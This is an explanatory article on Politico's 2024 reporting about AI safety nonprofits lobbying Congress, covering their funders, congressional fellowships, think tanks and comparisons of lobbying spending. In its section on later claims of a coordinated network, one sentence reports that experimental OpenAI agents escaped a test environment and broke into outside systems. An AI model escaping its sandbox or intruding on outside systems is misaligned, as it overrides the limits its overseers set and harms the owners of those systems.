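# Politico's 2024 reporting on AI safety groups lobbying Congress

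## What Politico reported in 2024, and about whom

In February 2024, Politico published *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, Brendan Bordelon's story about two small American nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), that had begun lobbying Congress on artificial intelligence. Both groups feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction and wanted Congress to act before it did. Bordelon reported that they had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year.

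Bordelon wrote that the money came from organizations with close ties to the AI industry. He named Open Philanthropy, financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Lightspeed Grants, backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. People with these worries had previously tried to influence Washington more quietly, through think tanks and congressional fellowships, and Bordelon treated the move to direct lobbying as an escalation.

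The story's opening paragraphs describe policies proposed by CAIP, which wanted Congress to make AI developers liable for "severe harms", require permits for developing "high-risk" systems (usually called licensing), and let regulators pause AI projects in a clear emergency. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the other group, the CAIS Action Fund, told Politico by email that the risks of AI "remain neglected" while the technology moves fast.

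Critics, whom the opening paragraphs do not name, saw "a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition". They complained that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from existing harms, such as lost jobs and discrimination, and that the groups' proposals would raise barriers to entry for smaller AI firms. CAIP was asking for a good deal of regulation, so the phrase about heading off regulation makes sense only if the critics meant rules about present harms, which the talk of extinction would crowd out. Either complaint could be true without the other. A group could, for example, distract Congress without favoring the big companies.

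The dispute extended beyond these two groups. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner (2024) described a feud between AI "doomers" and "ethicists" and argued that it was holding back AI governance.

Much of the money on the "doomer" side came from people close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with money and work. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI, reasoning that even a small chance of averting an enormous loss is worth a lot. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, made that argument in a public appeal for funds in May 2025, in which he also said he had been an effective altruist for 15 years. Open Philanthropy was the movement's best-known grantmaker. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it became Coefficient Giving in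 November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*.

### What counts as lobbying, and which nonprofits may do it

An organization that pays people to lobby federal officials about legislation generally has to register, name its lobbyists and report its spending every quarter. The figures are approximate. According to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that keeps a database of the filings, the law requires only amounts rounded to the nearest $10,000. An outside lobbyist who earns less than $3,000 from a client in a quarter does not have to disclose the amount, and the threshold for organizations with lobbyists on staff was $13,000. Some filers also include money that does not belong in the report, such as spending on state lobbying.

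A grant to a think tank, or a stipend for a fellow in a senator's office, does not appear in these reports as the donor's lobbying. The two registrations of 2023 therefore marked a change in the kind of activity and also made some of it visible. No comparable quarterly figures existed for the earlier, quieter work.

Under US tax law, a 501(c)(3) organization is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may lobby only a little and may not back candidates. A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organization, may lobby for its mission without limit and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), which Green-Lowe counted among its advantages because it let the group argue for particular laws and candidates. CAIP went on to endorse two candidates for Congress. Many causes keep one organization of each type, the charity for research and education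 and the other for politics. CAIS did this, and Politico's story is hard to follow without knowing it.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who, according to Green-Lowe, had no political experience. Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, led it at first. Green-Lowe, a former product-safety litigator, joined as legislative director and later took over. Impala, a database of nonprofits, lists Larsen, Jeffrey Ladish and Nate Soares as CAIP's board members. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations to warn of extinction from AI.

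In 2023 the founders described their purpose as building a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. They proposed a new federal authority that would monitor AI hardware, license the most advanced systems and hold emergency powers to shut down development. They also said they would tell lawmakers openly that the risk of extinction was their reason.

The lobbying filings are consistent with this. In the registration that appears in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, the group gave its purpose as supporting legislation against catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose AI. It named as its lobbyist Jakub Kraus, an early staff member with a background in computer science. The same record mentions the AI Labeling Act of 2023, a disclosure bill from Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii. This counts slightly against the diversion charge, since labeling addresses a present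 problem. But one bill is weak evidence, and CAIP never claimed that such problems were its main concern.

CAIP may also have hired professional lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* covers lobbying for a client with that slightly different name, which is probably the same group. The lobbying team included a former chief of staff to two House members.

When Politico's story came out, CAIP had not yet published a full draft of the law it wanted. It released its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. A year later, it revised the bill to rely more on mandatory private audits and less on bureaucracy, hoping to appeal to Republicans. A small government office would check the audits and could block the release of any system whose audit it found unsatisfactory. By then Green-Lowe had a team of ten and needed about $1.6 million a year to keep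 it. He counted 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. CAIP closed later in 2025.

### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

CAIS is a larger and more academic organization. Dan Hendrycks founded it in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. It is a 501(c)(3) based in San Francisco. It does technical research and field-building, which means drawing new researchers into AI safety and supporting them. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* puts its 2024 revenue at $10.2 million.

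The lobbying that Politico reported under CAIS's name was done by a separate body, the CAIS Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that dates from July 2023. Its lobbying registration took effect on September 11, 2023, and CAIP's on November 20. Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc* lists two employees at the end of 2023, based on the fund's tax filing.

The fund's accounts allow a rough check on Politico's figure. Siviq, another site that compiles nonprofits' tax filings, gives the fund's 2024 expenses as $2,394,762, up $2,255,623 from the year before, so the fund spent about $139,000 in all of 2023. If close to $100,000 of that went to lobbying in the last quarter, lobbying made up roughly 70 percent of the fund's first-year spending. The two kinds of filing may count costs differently, but the figures are at least compatible, and they suggest that the fund did little besides lobbying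 at first.

The CAIS Action Fund also describes its politics differently from CAIP. It calls itself nonpartisan and says it wants to maintain US leadership in AI and protect against national security threats. Its current policy positions include a registry of cutting-edge AI chips, hardware that would make chips unusable in unauthorized countries, and protection for whistleblowers. These positions may well have changed since early 2024. Still, Bordelon attributed the permit scheme to CAIP alone, and the two groups' appearance in one story is no reason to assume it was part of the Action Fund's program.

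### Who paid whom

Bordelon named the two funders together, as sources of money for "the groups". The grant records separate them.

| Source of money | CAIS | CAIS Action Fund | CAIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2022–23 | $11.05 million | none known | none known |
| Tallinn, 2023 | $909,000 | $600,000 | a Lightspeed grant, amount unclear |
| Tallinn, 2024 | $1,146,000 | $1,621,000 | $288,000 |

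Open Philanthropy's money went to CAIS, the research charity. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a recommendation of $5,160,000 for general support in November 2022. A second grant of $4,025,729 followed in April 2023, according to *Center for AI Safety* (2023) by Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay such grants. The third, $1,866,559 in October 2023, was an "exit grant", which Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2023) explains as about one year of operating support. Bordelon could therefore fairly write in February 2024 that CAIS drew money from Open Philanthropy, but the funder had arranged to end its support four months earlier.

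Tallinn's money reached all three organizations. Lightspeed Grants was a fast-turnaround program run by Lightcone Infrastructure, with Tallinn as primary funder, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. Tallinn also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of recommenders estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant organization. The recommenders then take turns allotting money through an algorithm. Tallinn decides how much weight each recommender gets and can adjust the final result.

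In 2023 this process yielded $893,000 for CAIS, plus $16,154 through Lightspeed, and $600,000 for the Action Fund, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). Cause IQ, which publishes data from tax filings, lists the Action Fund's total revenue that year as $718,870. If the whole $600,000 arrived in 2023, Tallinn supplied about five-sixths of the lobbying arm's income. The 2024 amounts in the table are recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and a few of those grants may not have gone through.

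CAIP said in 2023 that its first funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. The size of the Lightspeed grant is unclear because the published list for that year has no entry under CAIP's name. Green-Lowe recalled that several individual donors wrote six-figure checks in 2024 after a half-hour video call. He also listed Open Philanthropy among the funders he had approached without success.

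No known grant shows that Moskovitz was paying for the campaign to license AI developers, though a reader of Politico's opening paragraphs could easily conclude that he was. His money helped the Action Fund indirectly, by building up the research organization that shares its name and founder. But the licensing proposal came from CAIP, which was funded by Tallinn's money and gifts from individuals.

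Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, as a reader pointed out in reply to Green-Lowe's appeal. The reader praised him for funding groups that want to slow AI down all the same. A critic could say that an investor in a leading company might welcome rules that burden its smaller rivals. The investment alone doesn't show which of them is right, but a power to halt frontier development would threaten Anthropic as much as any other company.

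### The word "doomsayers"

The headline called the groups "doomsayers", a word for people who predict disaster that usually implies the prediction is foolish. In the opening paragraphs, Bordelon used the plainer terms "nonprofits" and "groups", though he called the extinction risk "alleged".

The Technoskeptic, a magazine openly critical of the technology business, objected to Politico's treatment of the groups in *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*. The writer complained that Politico had not called them AI safety advocates, and complained even more that it had emphasized lobbying spending of $100,000 a quarter while leaving out what the industry spent, which the magazine put at 200 times as much or more. The story's opening paragraphs indeed give no figure for industry lobbying. The magazine's ratio is a guess, since it starts from companies' lobbying on every subject and assumes that a fifth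 concerned AI, but it would have to be wildly wrong for the groups to have outspent the industry.

The Technoskeptic was less fair in suggesting that Politico had accused the groups of secretly working for big AI companies. Bordelon attributed the smokescreen theory to critics. The missing comparison is a fair complaint about the February story but a weaker one about his reporting as a whole, because he covered industry's role in other stories. In December 2023 he had written about congressional staffers whose pay came from Google, Microsoft and others. A later story, quoted at length in a forum post titled *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta.

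After Politico's story, a letter on the deeplearning.ai site, *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, still used the label "doomsayers", though its writer professed respect for the intellectual honesty of anyone sincerely worried about extinction. By 2025, Green-Lowe felt that his group, CAIP, had largely shaken off its image as a billionaire's pet project. A commenter who worked in government relations was less sure, and replied that coverage like Politico's had tied advocacy groups to their funders, which raised the risk for any prominent donor who paid for work on federal policy. The commenter did not know whether this had cost CAIP any money.

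## Fellowships, think tanks and lobbyists: how donors' money reached Congress

Four months before the lobbying story, Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It was also giving large grants to research institutes that Congress consults on technology. Direct lobbying later became a third route for donors' money. The three routes differ considerably in how much outsiders can see.

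### Fellows in congressional offices

A congressional fellow works in a lawmaker's office, usually for a year or two, while someone outside Congress pays the salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains and places fellows, began in 2022 with help from Open Philanthropy, which set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first cohort. Bordelon found that by October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's top three lieutenants on AI. Another Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers.

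Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows both on Capitol Hill and in the executive branch. But the law's definition of a federal agency, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), covers executive agencies, courts and bodies such as the Library of Congress, but not the offices of senators or representatives. Those offices take fellows under the ethics rules of their own chambers.

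Both chambers restrict what fellows may do. Senate fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that pays them, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), members should not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsoring organization.

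Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on Congress, told Bordelon that fellows should stay away from any issue on which their funder has specific policy interests. He described the Horizon program as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy did have policy interests, since it wanted the government to take catastrophic risks seriously. Calling it the AI industry is an exaggeration, even though Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. House and Senate rules mainly concern benefits to a sponsor or an industry, and they may not cover a charity that only wants its view of the world to prevail.

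Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even at the start, when Horizon's founders ran the program as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

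An older description of the fellowship makes these replies harder to accept in full. A Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 described the program as open to applicants who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. The document also included praise for "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview, so it doesn't prove that the program turned skeptics away. But a fellowship that advertises for people who share its funder's interests will tend to attract them even without screening. Open Philanthropy also evidently helped describe whom the program wanted. By October 2023 the language was gone from Horizon's own web page, which could reflect a new policy or just new wording.

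Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently, but he did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Levine would not give a total either. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. Horizon may well have made its own decisions, but it had an obvious reason to keep that donor happy.

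Spokespeople for Heinrich and Blumenthal said that the senators make the decisions, and Heinrich's called him "the decider". Blumenthal's would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's said that his fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. All this is probably true, but an aide who writes the briefing or the first draft narrows the senator's choices. Fellows seem to have been close to such work. Open Philanthropy promised on a web page that they would be "drafting legislation", and photographs show two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. Bordelon did not identify a provision that any fellow had written or changed.

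The Washington Examiner found a profile on Horizon's website of a fellow who had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Many effective altruists favor such limits on selling advanced chips to China, but so do national security hawks with no interest in the movement. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that the fellows disagreed about both export controls and effective altruism.

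### What the public can learn about fellows

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to paying fellows through Horizon and wanted full disclosure. He thought the arrangement suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, the movement or AI companies. He compared it to a hypothetical case in which AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, funded foreign policy experts for Hill offices through a supposedly separate foundation.

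Senate offices must file a report when an outside-paid fellow arrives, every quarter after that and when the fellow leaves, according to guidance from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021). The *United States Senate Manual* requires each report to give the source and amount of the fellow's pay. Fellowships, like lobbying, are therefore covered by quarterly public reports, but the fellows' reports are much less useful. When POGO examined them, people had to visit a Senate office to read them. About 14 percent of the 442 reports from April 2016 to July 2018 were missing the source of the income. POGO also checked 230 Senate placements listed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, and found both required forms for only 30 percent. The House had no reporting requirement. These figures predate Horizon, and compliance may have improved since.

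Even a complete form has to name only the fellowship's sponsor, not the sponsor's donors, so a Horizon fellow could fill it in correctly without mentioning Open Philanthropy. Skaggs was right about that gap. His suspicion of deliberate masking has less support, because Horizon listed its fellows and their placements online, and Bordelon used that list.

Zwetsloot and Levine also pointed out that AAAS and a nonprofit called TechCongress fund technology fellows in Congress. Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that AAAS had just placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 percent of the money, and Horizon had added $150,000. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI. Stretton objected to this too, comparing it to big banks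 paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

TechCongress was stricter. It had started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but had since stopped taking corporate funds, and its founder saw it as a red flag when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. Horizon's practice was common, but the comparison with AAAS won't reassure people who object to industry-funded fellows in general.

### Think tanks and a private proposal

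Think tanks supply Congress with studies, expert witnesses and sometimes draft policies. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and $42 million more in 2021, making it almost the center's only funder. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND, one of the country's oldest think tanks, $5.5 million for work on the risks of advanced AI, and in May it gave RAND $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and the founding director of CSET, could spend both RAND grants at his discretion.

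Open Philanthropy published grants like these on its website, but what researchers tell lawmakers in private is harder to trace. On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Bordelon called a well-known effective altruist, emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups established by the founder of eBay. He attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He added that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

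RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted privacy because the document was not final. People often keep drafts private for that reason, but this one had already gone to about 40 of the people it was meant to persuade. The episode supports the charge of hidden influence better than anything Bordelon found about the fellowships. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Open Philanthropy could push Congress toward its policies without lawmakers knowing about the conflicts of interest. "It's all kind of hidden," he said.

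Hiday said that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions, and CSET's spokesperson also claimed full independence. The dates give RAND some support, because Alstott was circulating a detailed plan in the same month as the AI grant and so had probably formed his views before the money came. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) similarly argues that donors in general often back people who already agree with them, and that this still gives wealthy people's preferences a larger place in the debate.

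That article concerns Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny brought from CSET to the Biden White House under the 1970 law. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so the donor did not end up paying for his government work. It is unclear how typical this was, because the federal personnel office does not know how often agencies use the law, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

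RAND's clearest success came in the executive branch. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, asked about RAND's part in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, and wrote that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony that September. A RAND spokesperson had mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions. If Cruz counted correctly, RAND had a great deal of influence, but Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, and their contacts there may have mattered more than the grants. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, citing the February 2024 Politico story.

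Some RAND employees also worried that their institution had become a vehicle for putting the movement's ideas into policy, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter.

### What registration changed

The lobbyists who registered for CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund in late 2023 openly asked Congress for laws, and anyone could follow their work in the quarterly reports. CAIP was also frank about its fear of human extinction, unlike a researcher who asks people to keep a licensing plan off the internet.

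Lobbying, the new channel, was the most open of the three about the work, but in some respects it disclosed the least about the money, because lobbying reports generally leave out the client's donors. Anyone could look up Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, while the individuals who wrote six-figure checks to CAIP in 2024 remain anonymous.

Registered lobbying added to the older channels, which kept running. Good Ventures' $11.8 million went to Horizon in the same year that the lobbyists registered. The funders were largely different, since the known money for lobbying came from Tallinn and individual donors, not Open Philanthropy. The new lobbying reports made only the lobbying more visible and included nothing about Horizon or RAND.

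### The defense that this is ordinary advocacy

Defenders of the groups say that advocates for every cause in Washington pay for research, train future staff and lobby, and that AI companies have far more money to do so. Effective altruists complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as strange and possibly sinister. The headlines of his two 2023 articles on fellows slightly support this complaint: in one, Open Philanthropy's network "took over Washington", while in the other, tech giants merely "funded" some staffers. The articles are more even-handed, and Stretton raises the same objection in both.

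Industry also has indirect ways to reach Congress. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes a nonprofit, full of lobbyists for companies such as OpenAI, that paid for staff trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reports that another industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules.

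The critics were organizing too. In September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and others held a Capitol Hill briefing on how existing AI systems harm civil rights. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that this loose alliance was far outmatched by Open Philanthropy's network, whose members she called "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology". AI safety groups make a similar complaint about the industry's advantages.

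None of this answers Stretton's objection that the ordinary practice is itself wrong. Zwetsloot had a better argument, that government offices need technical experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He would have preferred permanent staff, and hoped that programs like his would one day be unnecessary. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, it still relies on industry briefings and fellows. The shortage makes outside help understandable, but it also makes the source of that help more important, because an office without its own expert can't easily tell when a fellow's advice is one-sided.

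### Later claims of a coordinated network

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI czar, extended the complaint from Washington to the whole country. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organizations and attributed more than $1 billion in funding to a small circle of donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest.

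Weiss-Blatt's map is useful evidence of shared funding but much weaker evidence of shared direction, since it includes university labs and blogs as well as advocacy groups. Sacks also pointed to polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of donors' money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

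The Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026, when several leading figures in AI were calling for slower development. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they led to legislation.

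Curi and Caputo obtained a memo by an outside Trump adviser that was circulating in the White House (*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026). The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and pointed to the ties around Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including the marriage of his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, to Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy. Bordelon had reported that marriage three years earlier. The September attacks brought the charge to a much bigger audience but added hardly any new evidence.

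In October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. On July 21, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter. Wang linked Guidelight's leaders to the effective altruism movement through former jobs, political donations and, in one case, an account on the movement's online forum, and linked Encode AI to the movement through its funders.

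These links suggest the organizers knew where to find money and allies, which may explain how they produced a letter so fast. They do not show that anyone planned the campaign before the incident, and the organizers acknowledged the help they had received. Wang also considered it significant that Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI "kill switch" bill within two days of the disclosure and had accepted donations from Anthropic. But Lieu had told Politico in 2024 that he would need to know the specific threat before he could legislate on advanced AI. The incident provided a specific threat, and he cited it when he introduced the bill.

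Members of the movement answered that it is too loosely organized to run a plot. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that global health and development had for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Even if so, AI policy was a small field in 2023, and a modest share of a large fortune could have a large effect on it. Others stressed that the movement has no leader and that its members disagree. But donors can shape a field without a leader if they choose who in it gets paid. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, was glad that nobody speaks for the movement, but said it had grown large enough to be "really influencing the world".

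## What the groups spent, beside the AI industry

The Technoskeptic tried to compare the safety groups' spending with the industry's, which Politico's February story had not done. CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund had each spent about $100,000 in one quarter, or $800,000 a year between them at that rate. The magazine added about $150,000 for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that lobbies on AI safety, and compared the total with the $957 million that "AI cheerleaders" had spent on lobbying in 2023, roughly $1,000 for every dollar the safety groups spent.

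The magazine was right about which side had more money, but the ratio depends almost entirely on what one counts. Other defensible ways of counting give a ratio close to 3,000 to 1, or put the safety groups ahead.

### Where the ratio of 1,000 to 1 comes from

The $957 million figure comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money. According to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, it covers lobbying on all issues by organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023, so it can far exceed what they spent on lobbying about AI. For example, the American Medical Association spent $21.2 million on lobbying in one year, and *AI Lobby Expands* points out that AI was probably a small part of that.

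Not all of the $957 million came from industry. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, compiled its own list of 566 organizations that lobbied on AI and related issues in 2023. It included 63 advocacy groups, 53 clients in education and 12 in organized labor. CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund also lobbied on AI that year, so the $957 million should include their spending.

The Technoskeptic's more cautious ratio of 200 to 1 counts only a fifth of the $957 million. Nobody knows how much of the total went to lobbying on AI, because lobbying reports don't divide spending by topic. But the safety groups would have matched that amount only if it were less than a tenth of one percent of the total.

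The magazine's figure for the safety side is too high for 2023. Both groups registered only late in the year, and the Action Fund spent about $139,000 on all its activities. The two groups probably spent about $200,000 on lobbying that year, or $350,000 with the Future of Life Institute included. The same $957 million is more than 2,700 times that $350,000.

The magazine's estimate was a little high as a forecast of CAIP's spending in later years. Legis1, a site that summarizes lobbying reports, gives CAIP's total as $483,720 from December 2023 through the first quarter of 2025. It then lists $74,165 for the second quarter and a running total that doesn't agree with the earlier one, but either total works out to between $80,000 and $90,000 a quarter. The Action Fund grew much faster. Its expenses for all purposes were $2.4 million in 2024, so the two groups together can't have spent much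 more than $2.7 million on lobbying that year.

Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) uses a narrower measure of industry spending, putting tech lobbying at $68 million in 2023 and $85.6 million in 2024. That money also went to lobbying on children's online safety, privacy, broadband and patents. Tech Edition (2025) gives a lower 2024 figure for the broader tech industry, $61.5 million, presumably because it covers a different set of companies. It also reports that OpenAI spent $260,000 and Anthropic $280,000 in 2023.

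| Lobbying counted for 2023 | Amount | Per safety dollar, if the groups spent $950,000 | Per safety dollar, if they spent $350,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who lobbied on AI, all issues | $957 million | $1,007 | $2,734 |
| One-fifth of that | $191 million | $201 | $547 |
| Tech companies, all issues | $68 million | $72 | $194 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $540,000 | $0.57 | $1.54 |

### A comparison that favors the critics

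OpenAI and Anthropic each spent an average of $65,000 to $70,000 a quarter on lobbying in 2023. Each of the two nonprofits spent more than that in the last quarter of the year. Of the available comparisons, this one best supports critics who saw a well-funded campaign.

The comparison between the groups' spending and the industry's is also fragile. *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, the Center for AI Policy's own paper, puts OpenAI's 2023 spending at $380,000, or $95,000 a quarter, which is close to what each nonprofit spent. OpenAI also had less need of lobbyists because senators wanted to meet its chief executive, Sam Altman, and it relied at first on his visits and testimony.

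In 2024 OpenAI's lobbying spending jumped to $1.76 million, according to Tech Edition, though CAIP put it at $1.13 million. Anthropic's rose to $720,000. CAIP spent far less than either company. The Action Fund may have outspent Anthropic, since it would have needed only half of its budget to do so.

But two young companies don't represent the AI industry well. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main backers, spent nearly $20 million on lobbying over 2023 and 2024, by the Center for AI Policy's count. Meta spent $24 million in 2024 alone, according to Green-Lowe. Both companies lobby on many subjects, but a small fraction of either sum would pay for CAIP's lobbying for years.

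Critics can count grants to think tanks and fellowships as spending by the safety side. Good Ventures' money for Horizon and Open Philanthropy's AI grant to RAND came to about $17.3 million in 2023. With those included, the safety side spent about 33 times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic spent on lobbying, and about a quarter as much as the tech companies in Axios's count. This comparison is worth taking seriously if influence in Washington runs mainly through experts and staff. But the grants may cover more than one year, and adding grants to only one side is about as misleading as counting the doctors' whole lobbying budget on the other. A fair comparison would also include the fellows, trade associations and staff trips that companies pay for, and no one has a total for those.

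### How many lobbyists each side had

Counting lobbyists rather than dollars partly avoids the problem of including money spent on other issues. Public Citizen found that clients hired lobbyists to work on AI-related issues 3,410 times in 2023. These hires involved 2,136 people, since one lobbyist can work for several clients. Corporations and their trade groups made 85 percent of the hires. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 81 lobbyists and Microsoft had 60. In 2025, CAIP had two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

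The numbers have kept growing. A later Public Citizen study, *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. Corporate clients made 82 percent of the hirings. The later study also searched for mentions of data centers, so its totals aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

By this measure the corporate side was ahead by about five to one, a much smaller lead than in the spending totals. The count is also imperfect, because it includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI in a single report. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association had 30 AI lobbyists in 2023, who were probably not much concerned with whether developers of advanced systems should need a license. Universities, unions and advocacy groups made the remaining hires, and not all of those were for AI safety either.

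### The industry's campaign in 2024

Three months after his story on the safety groups, Bordelon reported in Politico that their opponents were winning. IBM and Meta led the opposing campaign, which also included Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They had been "pouring tens of millions of dollars" into stopping strict rules for advanced AI and getting lawmakers to worry about China instead, according to passages quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*. This figure is more useful than the $957 million because it covers one campaign on one subject. Even $20 million would be about 20 times what The Technoskeptic thought the safety groups spent in a year.

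IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, told Politico that his team had outmaneuvered the AI safety lobby, which had fewer connections in Washington and knew less about how the city works. Lobbyists have reason to boast, but some lawmakers did sound less worried than before. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said that more of his colleagues now doubted the danger. His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, had been "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023 but was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on it.

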